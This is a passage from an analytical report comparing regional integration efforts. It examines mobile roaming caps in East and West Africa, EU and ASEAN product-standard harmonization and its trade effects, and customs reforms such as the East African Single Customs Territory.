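In October 2018 the common price broke down. 256 Business News' *Grey traffic brings down One Network Area initiative* (2018) reports test calls from Uganda that cost 600 Ugandan shillings a minute instead of 360, and cites an industry source who said operators had decided to suspend the tariff. The EastAfrican's *One Network Area* (2018) found that the price of roaming calls had risen from 10 cents to 16. The head of Kenya's regulator said the scheme worked "on paper" but had gaps in its implementation. The New Times' *Look into regional roaming cost challenges as a matter of urgency*, an opinion piece, put some operators' charges only slightly above the cap.

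Both news reports blame differences in tax. Uganda taxed international traffic at 9 cents a minute, while terminating a regional call on its networks cost less than 5 cents. An industry source told The EastAfrican that traffic from one network in the region fell 70 percent when Uganda installed a system to detect disguised calls. If that is accurate, most of that network's apparent regional traffic had been fraudulent, and the early growth figures deserve more suspicion than the ITU study gave them.

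The estimates of lost money are harder to believe. Both reports mention a billion Ugandan shillings a day, about $262,000, but one attributes this loss to a single operator and the other to the whole country. That would be $96 million a year, 20 times what a Ugandan operator had estimated for 2015, and neither report explains the calculation.

Enforcement was also uneven. All four states had agreed to close the loopholes, but Rwanda Today reported that only Uganda and Rwanda had systems that could distinguish regional calls from those originating outside the region. A smuggler needed only one state without such a system, so a gap in one state weakened enforcement in all four.

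The scheme survived and grew. Tanzania and Burundi held back in 2014, although the treaty bound them as much as it bound Kenya, but the EAC lists both as having joined later. The Democratic Republic of Congo and Somalia, the EAC's newest members, remain outside the scheme. Participants in the EAC's (2025) consultations with governments, regulators and operators said the scheme had greatly reduced roaming costs but still needed fraud controls, limits on permanent roaming and clear regional enforcement. They also said few consumers seemed to know about it.

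In 2026 the EAC secretariat reported that operators were setting their own tariffs in defiance of the caps. Zawya, which carried the finding, compares current prices with a cap of 7 cents a minute. Vodacom in Tanzania charged 9.6 cents, MTN in Rwanda 8.2 and Yas, also in Tanzania, up to 29. But in 2014 the 7-cent cap applied to wholesale charges, and the retail cap was 10 cents. If those caps still hold, Vodacom and MTN are under the retail cap and only Yas exceeds it. Nobody can measure compliance reliably until it is clear which cap applies to which price.

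The rules are also out of date. The EAC's original cap covered only voice calls, according to Mwananchi, and traders and tourists now depend on data. ITWeb Africa's *East Africa bloc targets cheaper regional roaming* reports that governments met in May 2026 to prepare a new framework. Officials acknowledged that the old one had not gone far enough, according to Burundi Times' *EAC seeks new regional roaming framework after earlier reforms fall short*. In November 2026, twelve years after the first order, the EAC was still looking for a regional way to monitor what operators charge.

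### West Africa: a regulation that needs a hundred agreements

ECOWAS adopted a roaming regulation in December 2017. It covers every mobile operator in the member states and sets a common legal and pricing framework, but it encourages states to settle the details in bilateral agreements. A Togolese regulator presented a scorecard of the results, *Initiative régionale sur l'itinérance mobile internationale* (ITU, 2025), at an ITU workshop in February 2025.

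| Step | Average for the 15 states |
|---|---|
| National anti-fraud committee | 100% |
| Removal of surcharges on international calls | 93% |
| Publication of the regulation in the official gazette | 67% |
| Working anti-fraud system | 53% |
| Roaming agreements between operators | 13% |
| Roaming services open to travellers on ECOWAS terms | 13% |

A government can take the steps at the top of the table by itself. The last two need a partner, and the figures for those drop sharply. Senegal and Cabo Verde had completed all seven preparatory steps on the scorecard but had no roaming agreements. Nigeria, by far the largest member, had none either.

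The scorecard also lists agreements between national regulators. It records 28 signatures out of a possible 210, but it counts each pair of states twice, so states had concluded 14 of 105 possible agreements. Six states had signed none, Côte d'Ivoire had signed six, and The Gambia, Liberia and Sierra Leone had all signed with one another.

In every country, the share of services open to travellers equals the share of operator agreements signed. Unless officials entered the same figure for both measures, operators delivered the service once they had an agreement, and the obstacle to implementation was reaching one. Most states had already given up the surcharge, so lost tax cannot be the whole reason that roaming stalled.

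ECOWAS (2026) announced in February that more than half of its members had put at least one bilateral agreement into operation. This is consistent with the scorecard, in which nine of 15 states had signed at least one. The regulation's success rate could be 93 percent counting surcharges removed, 60 percent counting states with at least one partner, or 13 percent counting pairs of states with an agreement. Travellers benefit only if the two countries on their journey have signed an agreement with each other, so the 13 percent figure is closest to what the public gets, although it gives rarely travelled routes the same weight as busy ones.

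In April 2026 regulators also launched free roaming between Togo and Senegal and between Senegal and Benin, under agreements they had signed in December 2025. The two agreements have identical terms, which is a first for the region according to Togo First's *Togo, Benin and Senegal launch free community roaming services* (2026). Repeating the same terms in bilateral agreements may be a way to build a common rule. Togo now has seven roaming partners, and the service is working with six of them.

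ECOWAS has revised the regulation. At a workshop in Lagos in June, officials agreed to set reference rates, study costs and gradually introduce caps based on those costs (ECOWAS, 2026). They also kept bilateral agreements as the most practical route to compliance, because national tariffs differ so much. This is understandable, but it leaves the main obstacle in place, which is the number of agreements needed. ECOWAS now has 12 members instead of 15, but covering every pair still takes 66 agreements.

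### Why the three outcomes differ

| | Europe | East Africa | West Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | The regulation binds operators directly | Community decisions bind states, which then change their own rules | The regulation covers all operators, but states settle details in pairs |
| Enforcement | National regulators, who collect operators' figures twice a year | National regulators, with no regional monitoring of charges by November 2026 | National regulators, with a regional monitoring framework in draft in 2026 |
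| Public revenue at stake | Little, since the surcharges went to operators | Surcharges and excise duty on international calls | Surcharges, which 14 of 15 states have removed |
| Agreements needed between states | None beyond the common rule | None beyond the common rule | 105 with 15 members, 66 with 12 |

The number of agreements explains West Africa's slow progress better than formal legal force does, since ECOWAS regulations apply directly, as the EU's do. If the EU's 27 members had relied on bilateral agreements, they would have needed 351. In East Africa, where a single cap covered everyone, four states had cheaper roaming within about a year of the order. Problems came later, from taxes and weak monitoring. Legal force alone did not bring Tanzania into the scheme, which it stayed out of for years while bound by the EAC treaty.

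Three cases cannot show how much each of these differences mattered. European operators also had richer customers, better networks and a decade of gradually falling caps before surcharges ended. The comparison by Canzian and colleagues isolates the effect of the price rule on traffic, but does not show why operators obeyed it. In East Africa even the effect on traffic is uncertain, since nobody compared regional calls with a group the scheme did not affect. The obvious comparison, calls from outside the region, would be unreliable because smugglers were relabelling those calls.

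West Africa may offer a better test because the same regulation covered all its pairs of states in February 2025, when 14 pairs had an agreement and 91 did not. Comparing traffic on the two groups of routes before and after signing would show what an agreement adds. The states that signed first probably had the most travellers between them, so the comparison would need to use routes that were similar before signing.

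Even then, a fall in prices would not prove that the regional body was responsible. About a decade before the ITU study, the operator Celtel, later Zain, let its customers roam across its East African networks at home prices without a government order, and rivals formed an alliance to match it. That arrangement eroded, and some observers blamed new taxes and surcharges. Togo, one of the most active signatories in West Africa, has also agreed on free roaming with Gabon, which is not a member of ECOWAS and so is not subject to its regulation.

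## Case histories and trade data on product standards

Product rules are harder to harmonize than roaming caps because they contain many technical details, and products must be tested to find out whether they comply. A roaming cap is a single number, and a phone bill shows whether an operator respects it. The EU spent years trying to agree on the technical details of product rules in law before it changed its method.

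### Europe: from full detail to essential requirements

Early European directives on goods set out every technical and administrative requirement in the text. According to the European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), this was because national officials usually did not trust firms to take enough care over health and safety. In some fields, such as measuring instruments, public authorities even issued the certificates themselves.

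Until 1986 every member state had to agree to such a directive. With ten members and, say, 50 technical details in a text, there were 500 possible objections, any of which could hold it up. Meanwhile governments went on writing national rules. The European Commission (1980) warned that several states seemed tempted to use technical requirements as trade barriers to protect their own markets. A 1983 directive required governments to notify each other of draft regulations and wait three months before adopting them, or six if anyone objected. This could slow the growth of new barriers but did not remove existing ones.

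The European Court of Justice had already opened another route in 1979. The German company Rewe wanted to import Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur with 15 to 20 percent alcohol, but German law required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25 percent. Germany argued, among other things, that weak liqueurs might accustom people to drinking. The Court was unconvinced and thought a label stating the alcohol content would protect buyers well enough.

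Under the ruling, a firm that lawfully sells a product in one member state may in principle sell it in all of them. Another state can refuse the product only if its own rule serves a legitimate public interest and goes no further than necessary. This mutual recognition of rules puts the burden of justification on the importing state.

The ruling also meant that common laws needed to cover only essential requirements, since a state could no longer exclude foreign goods for failing any others. But the Court could not give officials a reason to trust a product they had never tested. The exception for health and safety was also wide. Chen and Mattoo (2004), in *Regionalism in Standards*, point out that it let a country with strict rules refuse to treat laxer ones as equivalent, so recognition helped least where states disagreed most about safety. Forty years after the ruling, the EU was still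 adding procedures to help firms whose products a state had turned away.

The Council of national ministers adopted the "New Approach" in May 1985. The Council (1985) divided the work between lawmakers, who set the essential requirements, and standards bodies, which write the details. For a toy, it works roughly like this:

1. The law sets an essential requirement, for example that a toy must not break into pieces that could choke a small child. The wording has to be precise enough for courts to enforce and for a certifier to apply even if no standard exists.
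2. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC, to write the technical specification. Their experts might choose a compression test at 110 newtons.
3. The Commission publishes a reference to the finished standard in the EU's official journal. A toy made to that standard then has a **presumption of conformity**, which means that authorities in every member state must treat it as meeting the law unless they have grounds to challenge it.
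4. The standard remains voluntary. A maker using an unusual material may choose another test, but then has to prove that the toy meets the essential requirement. Under the 1985 resolution, this took an attestation from an independent body.
5. National authorities inspect toys already on sale and can withdraw a dangerous one even if it has a certificate. They must tell the Commission whether the toy failed the requirement, the maker misapplied the standard, or the standard itself was faulty. If the Commission finds the withdrawal justified, the other states must act too.

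Under the New Approach, ministers could debate hazards such as choking and leave test details, such as the force in newtons, to engineers, who could update the test without a new directive. This soon proved insufficient to make states trust each other's products, so in 1989 and 1990 the Council added common procedures for conformity assessment. These range from a maker's own checks for simple products to full audits of design and production for risky ones. The European Commission counts some 27 directives based on the New Approach, against about 700 traditional ones for industrial products. A single New Approach directive can cover a whole industry, so the lower number does not indicate slow progress.

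The method's known weakness is that it depends on standards bodies delivering on time. When a standard is late, the maker has a legal duty but no easy way to show compliance. It must pay an independent body to judge the product against a broadly worded requirement, and two such bodies may judge differently. The ministers foresaw some of this in 1985, so they let national standards fill the gap temporarily and wanted the standards bodies to have suitable staff and technical facilities before taking on the work. The method also requires hazards that suit standardization, which has been a difficulty in the EU's use of it for AI.

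It is hard to say how much the New Approach achieved by itself, because its shorter laws arrived after the Court's ruling and at almost the same time as easier voting. Seven months after the New Approach, the European Council (1985), the meeting of heads of state and government, agreed on treaty changes that replaced unanimity with qualified majority voting on a range of internal market matters. The leaders kept unanimity for harmonizing turnover taxes. East Africa's common roaming price later broke down over tax differences, so tax may be harder for governments to harmonize than other subjects.

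Chen and Mattoo cite a 1998 European Commission review which found that, in most of the industries it examined, the common level was higher than most members' earlier levels. It was often only slightly below what the strictest states, such as Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands, wanted. This contradicts Maggi and Ossa's prediction that powerful producers would push common product rules below the national rules they replaced. It also fits badly with a model in which the median member decides. The common levels were probably high because the strict states were also rich and had large markets, which gave them more influence than one vote each.

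### ASEAN: cosmetics and medical devices

ASEAN has harmonized rules for both cosmetics and medical devices. The same secretariat supported both efforts and cannot enforce either set of rules, so any difference in outcome should have more to do with the sector than with the regional body.

| | Cosmetics | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement signed | 2003 | 2014 |
| National application | Common date of January 2008; Indonesia switched to the new system in 2011 | Malaysia passed its device law in 2012; Thailand applied the risk classes from 2021; Vietnam's revised decree took effect in 2022 |
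| Existing model | The EU's cosmetics directive | Guidance from the Global Harmonization Task Force, a group of regulators and manufacturers from rich countries |
| Before sale | The company notifies the authority | The authority or a certifier reviews most devices above the lowest risk class |

The cosmetics agreement consists largely of lists of banned or restricted ingredients. The company keeps a file showing that its product is safe, and the authority checks products once they are in the shops. A company must still notify each country separately, but no country has to run a laboratory test before the product goes on sale.

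Medical devices range from bandages to pacemakers. The agreement sorts them into four risk classes and gives manufacturers a common format for their application files. Each national authority still decides whether to admit a device, and to assess a pacemaker it needs staff who understand both the engineering and the clinical evidence. The common format makes files cheaper to prepare but doesn't provide authorities with the staff to review them.

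The most plausible reason devices took longer is the amount of expert assessment they need. Both sectors had a foreign model to copy, and international manufacturers had reason to want common rules in both, so neither factor explains the difference. This explanation fits the earlier prediction that a state can accept a rule but lack the resources to apply it.

The contrast between the cosmetics and medical device agreements is weaker than it first looks. Indonesia took more than seven years to apply the cosmetics agreement, about as long as Thailand and Vietnam took to bring in their device rules. The clearest difference is that the device agreement came 11 years later, and ASEAN may have started with the easier subject. ASEAN itself also changed between the two agreements, when it adopted a charter that gave it legal personality. Two sectors are too few to separate these explanations.

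### East Africa as a supplier of standards

East African Community (EAC) officials use trade studies to decide which standards to harmonize. Business groups and donors conduct these studies to find out which goods cross the region's borders and where differing standards get in the way. This is why maize, cement, milk and steel have common standards. One of 64 technical committees drafts each standard. Once the EAC approves it in Arusha, member states have six months to adopt it nationally.

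The official who chaired both the East African and the continental standards committees describes this process in TradeMark Africa's *Enabling Cross-Border Trade through Harmonisation of Standards at the Regional and Continental* (2022). One difficulty was that committee members used to national work kept arguing for national positions. The chair gives the example of a debate about drinking water in Kampala, which should not be repeated unchanged at regional level. The Community responded with a training manual and courses for selected committees.

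The East African Community (EAC) has its own standard for maize, but the test for aflatoxin, a poison that mould produces in badly stored grain, comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The EAC cannot join ISO as a bloc, but its member countries can join individually, so it recommends that each of them adopt the ISO test.

The chair put the number of harmonized East African standards at about 500, far below the 1,878 that the Community reported for July of the same year. The larger figure may include many international standards, but the chair's 500 supposedly included recommended ones too, so the counts are still inconsistent. The Community's adoption rate of more than 87 percent is also hard to interpret without knowing which standards are in the total. Even a high adoption rate is weak evidence that countries apply the standards, as the Tanzanian grain bag maker's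 experience at the Kenyan border in 2023 shows.

According to the chair, most of the current standards of ARSO, the African standards body, came from the EAC, which may be the only regional community in Africa to have harmonized standards. ARSO also copied the EAC's procedures and committee structure. The standards are close to what Hirshleifer called a best-shot good, since one region paid to write them and the other states could use them. The chair was not a neutral judge of East Africa's contribution, but would have known where the texts came from.

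Getting states to adopt the continental versions has been harder. ARSO had 42 members in 2022, and none had a legal duty to adopt its standards like the EAC's six-month rule. Uganda had adopted few African standards because it already had most of them as East African standards and saw no point in adopting the same text twice. A state can therefore have a low adoption rate even when its standards largely match the continental ones. For a state outside East Africa, the same low rate could mean that it applies different rules or has none.

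In 2024, African Union ministers adopted a continental framework for technical regulation to make national systems more alike. The framework still depends on each state to put it into national law, as Budoo (2025) explains in *Guidance for the setting-up of a National Technical Regulatory Framework (NaTReF)*.

### Laboratories as the limit in southern Africa

Copying a standard is much easier than testing products against it. People interviewed for *Regional Technical Regulations and Institutions* (Wood, 2016) said that SADC's accreditation service could take up to 18 months to accredit a laboratory, though official reports disputed this. Firms that then sought certification from the laboratory often waited about as long again. If both waits reached 18 months, a firm whose nearest laboratory was not yet accredited would wait three years for a certificate that its customers abroad would accept.

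The cause in both cases was a shortage of qualified assessors. A regional body cannot fix this shortage by approving another text, and laboratories that did find skilled people had to pay a high premium for them. Wood suggested scholarships that would commit graduates to work in the field. Equipment was also a problem, because precision measuring instruments are expensive and mostly imported. Wood proposed that South Africa and other larger states put older but working instruments into a shared bank for smaller states to borrow from.

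Donors paid for much of the system, and Wood worried less about their money than about their lack of coordination. Standards, measurement, accreditation and testing depend on one another, so a donor that equips a laboratory achieves little if no one can accredit it. The committee through which businesses were supposed to report problems barely functioned, so SADC also lacked the organized business demand that Mattli thought necessary. Wood thought a little travel money and better links to business associations would mostly fix the committee, but did not expect this to improve regulation much overall.

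### From cases to frequency

Case histories are useful for showing how something happened. The Council's resolution shows ministers moving technical detail out of the law, and the Ugandan example explains a low adoption rate that a statistician could easily misread. A history that shows the steps in order, with documents from the time, can also rule out some explanations, as the example of ASEAN's two foreign models does.

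Case histories are a poor guide to how often harmonization works. Cassis de Dijon and the East African catalogue are well known partly because they produced results, while committees that gave up early leave little to study. Estimating a success rate would require a list of every attempt, including the abandoned ones. Trade statistics avoid some of this selection because they cover thousands of products, including those no one chose to study.

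### Do common standards raise trade?

Schmidt and Steingress (2022), in *No double standards*, matched records of voluntary standards with trade between 26 countries from 1995 to 2014. They count a harmonization event when the importing country's standards body publishes a document that the exporting country's body has also published. Their equation is, in simplified form,

log(exports) = β·h + fixed effects

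Here h counts the years so far in which the two countries have harmonized at least one standard for the product, and β is roughly the proportional rise in exports for each such year. If Poland's toy exports to Spain rise after the two countries harmonize a standard, the fixed effects remove any part of the rise that comes from Poland exporting more toys to everyone, Spain importing more toys from everyone, or the two countries trading more of everything. This leaves the rise particular to toys between Poland and Spain.

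That rise averages 0.59 percent. With only basic controls, the estimate would have been more than 20 times as large, mainly because countries harmonize standards for goods they already trade heavily. Schmidt and Steingress found no sign that trade had begun to grow faster in the four years before a first harmonization event. The estimate was similar, 0.73 percent, when they counted only European standards, which national bodies have to adopt and a single country's firms would find harder to influence.

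A gain of 0.59 percent is small, but in a given year about 42 percent of the trade flows had at least one event. Together, these events account for 5 to 13 percent of the growth in trade among these countries, depending on whether the estimate uses one average effect or a separate effect for each industry. Even the lower figure is five times the contribution of tariff cuts, which were small in this period.

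The gains were unequal. In French customs data, only the largest quarter of exporters sold more after harmonization, by about 1.1 percent, and the number of firms exporting did not rise significantly. Schmidt and Steingress attribute this to the cost of redesigning a product and retooling a factory, which a large firm can spread over more sales. Trade within Europe accounted for more than 62 percent of the total effect, and trade among the six emerging economies accounted for 1 percent. The 1 percent figure mainly reflects how rarely those economies harmonized with each other, so it is not evidence that harmonization among poorer states fails. The sample includes only one African country, South Africa, and no ASEAN members.

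Standards on health, safety and the environment contributed only 6 percent of the effect. The data cover voluntary standards, so they are also an uncertain guide to binding rules, which every exporter must meet regardless of cost.

Chen and Mattoo studied binding European directives, using trade among 42 countries from 1986 to 2001. They estimate that each directive raised trade between the countries that adopted it by 32 percent in the industries it covered. This effect is very large, and it compounds under their method, so three directives on the same industry would multiply trade by 2.3. European countries were also integrating in many other ways at the time, which may explain part of the effect. Chen and Mattoo's main equation does not fully control for year-to-year growth in two countries' overall trade, and leaving out that control tripled the estimate in the Schmidt and Steingress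 data. The effect did not shrink when Chen and Mattoo added a partial correction, but they do not regard the test as conclusive.

Chen and Mattoo found that each directive raised imports from rich countries outside the arrangement by 34 percent but reduced imports from developing countries outside it by 16 percent. They attribute this to two effects of a common rule. It saves exporters the fixed cost of meeting a separate rule in each country, which most helps firms for which that cost is high. If the common rule is stricter than the old ones, it also raises the cost of producing each unit, which hurts firms that find compliance expensive.

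They tested this by separating importing countries that already had strict rules from those that probably had to tighten theirs.

| Change in imports per directive | Already strict | Probably tightened |
|---|---|---|
| From rich outsiders | +57% | +27% |
| From developing outsiders | +5% | −22% |

Developing countries lost sales only where the rules had probably become stricter, which suggests that the strictness of the rules caused the damage, not harmonization itself. The published article, *Regionalism in standards* (Chen and Mattoo, 2008), is more cautious about the size of the harm and concludes that harmonization "may reduce" outsiders' exports, especially to markets that raised their requirements.

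By contrast, Baller's *Trade effects of regional standards liberalization* (2007) found that harmonization had a negligible effect on trade between members. Rich countries outside the region gained a lot, while developing countries outside it did not seem to gain. Baller also found that liberalization mostly helped new firms start exporting, whereas Schmidt and Steingress found that existing exporters sold more.

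| Study | What the countries share | Effect on members | Effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Steingress | Voluntary standards | +0.59% per event | Not estimated |
| Chen and Mattoo | Binding directives | +32% per directive | Rich countries +34%, developing countries −16% |
| Baller | Harmonized technical rules | Negligible | Large gain for rich countries, no apparent gain for developing ones |

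Two of these studies find that when a region adopts common rules, rich countries outside it benefit more than poor ones. Both also find that agreements to accept each other's test results raise trade between the partners, although Chen and Mattoo's largest estimate, a tenfold rise, comes from industries that had hardly traded before. The studies don't establish how much a region's own trade will grow if it adopts common rules.

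The terms of a testing agreement greatly affect countries outside it. Some agreements accept a certificate only for goods made in the partner country. Chen and Mattoo estimate that such agreements cut imports from developing countries outside the agreement by 39 percent and from rich ones by 28 percent. Agreements without this restriction raised imports from both groups, and more from the developing countries.

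A stricter common rule can hurt poor exporters, and Mattoo cites the EU's aflatoxin limits as an example. When the EU harmonized these limits in the late 1990s, eight states had to tighten theirs drastically. By one estimate, African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to Europe may have fallen by as much as $670 million as a result. Mattoo therefore proposes that regions start from the less strict of their existing rules and tighten it only on credible evidence that it does not protect people well enough. That would shift the burden of proof onto regulators, who may have little evidence when a hazard is new. The trade figures do not show whether the tighter aflatoxin limit was worth the lost trade, because they leave out any benefit to consumers.

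## Clearance times before and after customs reform

Customs officials record when goods arrive and leave, which provides data on customs reforms that is usually missing for product standards. It is easy to show that clearance became faster in East Africa, but much harder to show that a regional rule was the reason.

### What a common tariff leaves undone

Members of a customs union charge the same duty on goods from outside, but goods may still stop at every internal border, as they did in East Africa after the East African Community (EAC) began its customs union in 2005. States valued goods differently, and each required its own declaration and its own bond, a guarantee, usually from an insurer, that covers the duty if the importer does not pay. Officials also had to switch off one country's electronic cargo seal at the border and switch on another's.

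The International Trade Centre's *Charting a roadmap to regional integration with the WTO Trade Facilitation Agreement* (2017) recommends that regional bodies harmonize these formalities too. Shared forms let a trader fill in one declaration for the whole journey, and linked computer systems let officials at the destination read it before the goods arrive. The goods also need a single point of clearance, which is possible only if the destination state trusts another state's officers or has its own there.

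### The East African Single Customs Territory

Suppose a Ugandan firm imports a container through Mombasa, in Kenya. Before 2014, Uganda had no officer at the port to collect its duty. If Kenyan officials let the container travel to the border first, someone could sell the goods in Kenya on the way without paying duty to either state. The Single Customs Territory, which the EAC's heads of state launched in January 2014, changed the order of events. Calabrese, te Velde and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Single Customs Territory*, describe a procedure that works roughly like this:

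1. The importer declares the goods to the Uganda Revenue Authority and pays the Ugandan duty before the container leaves Mombasa.
2. Ugandan officers stationed at the port release it.
3. Officials fit an electronic seal, which raises an alarm if the truck leaves its route, stops for unusually long or if someone tries to open the container.
4. Officials at the border confirm electronically that the truck has arrived. The seal comes off at the destination.

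A single customs bond covers the whole journey. The EAC borrowed this scheme from COMESA, which had spent a decade setting it up. Most EAC states also belonged to COMESA, which was useful here, though overlapping membership can leave a state with two conflicting common tariffs.

Each EAC member keeps its own customs duties. The Southern African Customs Union instead collects revenue at the port of entry and shares it among its members, favouring the smaller ones. Calabrese and colleagues say a similar deal was not possible in the EAC because its members had different currencies and depended heavily on customs revenue.

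Posting officers abroad also makes up for a lack of trust between states. EAC states had made little progress on recognizing each other's inspections, so a Kenyan officer could not inspect cargo bound for Uganda. Their rules differed too, for example on used car imports. The reform therefore changed where states clear goods much more than whose judgement they accept.

The states also kept separate computer systems. Kenya and Tanzania each had their own, while Burundi, Rwanda and Uganda used ASYCUDA, a customs program from the UN trade body UNCTAD. The states linked these systems but kept storing their data separately. Kenya, Uganda and Rwanda went first, and the more cautious Burundi and Tanzania joined later. Donors paid for much of the work. TradeMark Africa financed the cargo tracking and trained officials, and the World Bank and Germany's development agency also contributed. In 2023 donors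 were still supporting infrastructure and information exchange.

### Times and costs from Mombasa to Kampala

The most informative measurements come from freight companies' records, which *Trade facilitation, transport costs and the price of trucking services* (Eberhard-Ruiz and Calabrese, 2018) divides into stages. Between 2014 and 2016, the time to import a container to Kampala through Mombasa fell by almost ten days. All the improvement came from faster clearance at the port and at the container depot in Kampala. The road journey took five to six days throughout.

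Other figures are hard to reconcile with these. In an article carried by TradeMark Africa (2015), the head of the Kenya Shippers Council said that clearing and transporting cargo to Kampala had fallen from eight days to four, but the freight companies recorded more than four days for the road journey alone. According to the same article, clearing a container for Kampala cost $1,731, down from $3,375. Eberhard-Ruiz and Calabrese found that importers were paying $3,000 to $3,500 in 2016, including transport, down from $4,000 to $4,500 about five years earlier. The two estimates probably cover different charges.

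Customs reform may explain little of even the smaller saving. The price of trucking from Mombasa to Kampala fell by 25 percent between 2013 and 2016, while the cost of running a truck fell by 28 percent, mostly because fuel became cheaper. Eberhard-Ruiz and Calabrese estimate that each day cut from the journey would lower the price by about 6 percent, but journey times had not fallen.

At the port itself, the average container's stay at first rose from three and a half days to just over five as users learned the new system, according to Daily Monitor's *New system slows cargo clearance at Mombasa port*. 2014 is therefore a poor baseline, because some of the later improvement was probably recovery from this slowdown. In 2025 containers stayed for 106.7 hours, or about four and a half days, according to the Northern Corridor Transit and Transport Coordination Authority's *Northern Corridor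 Transport Observatory Report* (2026). If the measures are comparable, that is longer than before the reform, although the port was also handling record amounts of cargo.

### Rival explanations

New roads cannot explain the ten days, since time on the road did not change, but they may explain an earlier improvement. An OECD case history describes a World Bank project, begun in 2006 alongside road building by several donors, during which the journey time from Mombasa to Kampala fell from 15 days to five. The journey already took five to six days in 2014, so most of this gain must have come before the Single Customs Territory. It has become little faster since, taking 118 hours (just under five days) in the first half of 2026 against a target of 70 hours, according to the Northern Corridor Transport Observatory's *Biannual Report* (2026).

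One-stop border posts affect a different stage. Officials of both countries work together at these posts so that a truck stops only once. *One-stop border posts in East Africa* (Mendez-Parra and Calabrese, 2023) compares crossing times in 2011, before the posts opened, with those in 2018.

| Crossing (hours:minutes) | All trucks, 2011 | All trucks, 2018 | Containers, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busia, into Uganda | 14:20 | 3:40 | 14:25 |
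| Busia, into Kenya | 1:26 | 0:39 | 0:43 |
| Holili, into Tanzania | 22:59 | 2:55 | 5:58 |
| Mutukula, into Tanzania | 10:12 | 3:24 | 11:28 |

Trucks in general crossed much faster, but containers entering Uganda at Busia seem to have crossed no faster than before. The study uses the same 2011 figures for containers as for all trucks, so we do not know how long containers took that year. A lack of improvement would be surprising, because many containers carry the overseas imports that the Single Customs Territory was supposed to clear at the port. Mendez-Parra and Calabrese acknowledge that the improvements may also reflect the Single Customs Territory or changes in the wider economy.

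National reforms are the most serious rival explanation for shorter clearance times. At Malaba, the busiest crossing between Kenya and Uganda, the average time fell from 24 hours to four after the two customs authorities changed some of their own procedures. SSATP's *Policies, Regulatory Frameworks and Collaboration among Border Agencies are Critical* reported this in April 2013, before Malaba had fully become a one-stop post and before the Single Customs Territory. (SSATP is an African transport policy programme administered by the World Bank.) An evaluator who compared 24 hours with a figure from 2015 could easily have credited the regional reform with this earlier gain. But Eberhard-Ruiz and Calabrese cite a 2016 survey in which crossing into Uganda at Malaba took 22 hours. Either the gain had disappeared or the two figures measured different things.

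Kenya was also making other changes at the time. The *Logistics Performance Survey* (2014) lists a new berth at Mombasa, a national electronic system for trade documents and a series of directives from the government that took office in March 2013. Any of these could have shortened clearance at the port. They are less likely to have shortened the wait at the Kampala depot, where imports should spend less time if Ugandan officers have already cleared them at Mombasa. The shorter wait at Kampala is the best evidence that the Single Customs Territory sped up clearance, although Uganda had upgraded its customs software at about the same time.

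Donor money is harder to treat as a rival explanation because donors paid for the regional reform itself as well as for border posts and training. They also paid for much of the evidence. TradeMark Africa funded the guide by Calabrese and colleagues and the border post study, and it supports the Observatory.

### Why before-and-after figures are weak proof

Freight companies and customs authorities record how long shipments take for their own purposes, so an evaluator can compare times before and after a reform with little extra work. The result depends on which years, stages and definitions the evaluator chooses. *Impact of a Single Customs Territory in the East African Community* (Kamau and Odongo, 2020) cites World Bank figures in which the average time to export from EAC countries fell from 28 days in 2013 to about three in 2019. But the later figure appears to cover only the border stage,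 while the World Bank's earlier measure also included preparing documents and inland transport.

In Kamau and Odongo's trade data, the apparent effect of the Single Customs Territory depends on the years compared. Tanzania exported $419 million of goods to its EAC partners in 2013, $859 million in 2015 and $445 million in 2018. Measured from 2013, the territory appears to have doubled Tanzania's regional exports by 2015 but to have had almost no effect by 2018. They conclude that these exports stayed low.

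Officials' claims also need caution. The Kenya Revenue Authority's *Single Customs Territory a game changer in EAC trade* says that clearing a truck takes five to ten minutes, down from two to three days. Five to ten minutes may be how long an officer spends on the papers, but the average crossing times at Malaba and Busia in the surveys are all far longer.

The Single Customs Territory began with a limited number of goods and added others later. An evaluator could therefore have run a better test by comparing the two groups on the same road in the same months, but none of these studies did.

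### Southeast Asia's single window

ASEAN chose a narrower reform. A national single window lets a trader submit all documents for a shipment through one electronic system. The ASEAN Single Window connects these national systems so that they can exchange documents, but each state still clears goods itself. This requires much less trust than the East African method and puts no revenue at risk.

It still took 14 years for every member to take part. According to ASEAN, ministers signed the agreement in December 2005, and all members had ratified a protocol on its legal framework by 2017. That year they also gave electronic certificates of origin the same legal force as paper ones. These certificates entitle goods to the lower tariff within ASEAN. Five states began exchanging the electronic version in 2018, and all ten members at the time had joined by the end of 2019.

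By June 2025 all ten ASEAN members were also exchanging customs declarations. Laos was apparently the last to start, since the Vietnam National Trade Repository's *Status of ASEAN Single Window implementation* lists it as the one exception earlier that year. Only Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand were exchanging electronic plant health certificates. A state counts as connected however few certificates it sends, and ASEAN's overview gives neither the number of documents exchanged nor clearance times. The overview is therefore evidence that members implemented the system, but not of what effect it had.

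### Two reforms that stalled

In 1982 West African states signed a road transit convention under which a truck was to carry one logbook from origin to destination. But officials along the way charged for new logbooks and made trucks travel with a customs escort. Where states tried satellite tracking, some hauliers moved the device to another truck and diverted the goods. UNCTAD's *The ASYCUDA Journey in West Africa* (2022) calls the transit scheme "unworkable" and says ECOWAS spent 25 years trying to automate it.

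In 2000, ECOWAS launched a project to link its members' customs computers. Ministers approved the software in 2011, but the secretariat could not find the money to build it. In 2013, Côte d'Ivoire invited Burkina Faso and Mali to work on the design. Senegal joined them, the EU provided the funding, and ECOWAS adopted their specifications in 2015. Côte d'Ivoire and Burkina Faso exchanged the first live data in February 2019, and Togo, Benin and Niger connected within months.

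The two main contracts cost only $1.4 million, although states also had to pay for equipment and upgrades to their own systems. According to UNCTAD, donors hesitated because connecting every route at once seemed impossible, and became more willing once one route worked. East Africa also began with part of the region, when three states went ahead of the others.

The secretariat was still weak in 2022. It had no team to manage the project, only one of the five original regional developers was still working on it, and the project's headquarters had no internet connection of its own. No one had yet evaluated the system's effect. According to ECOWAS (2025), the system was operating in nine member states by May 2025, so the reform is no longer stalled. However, two of its first five users, Burkina Faso and Niger, have left the bloc.

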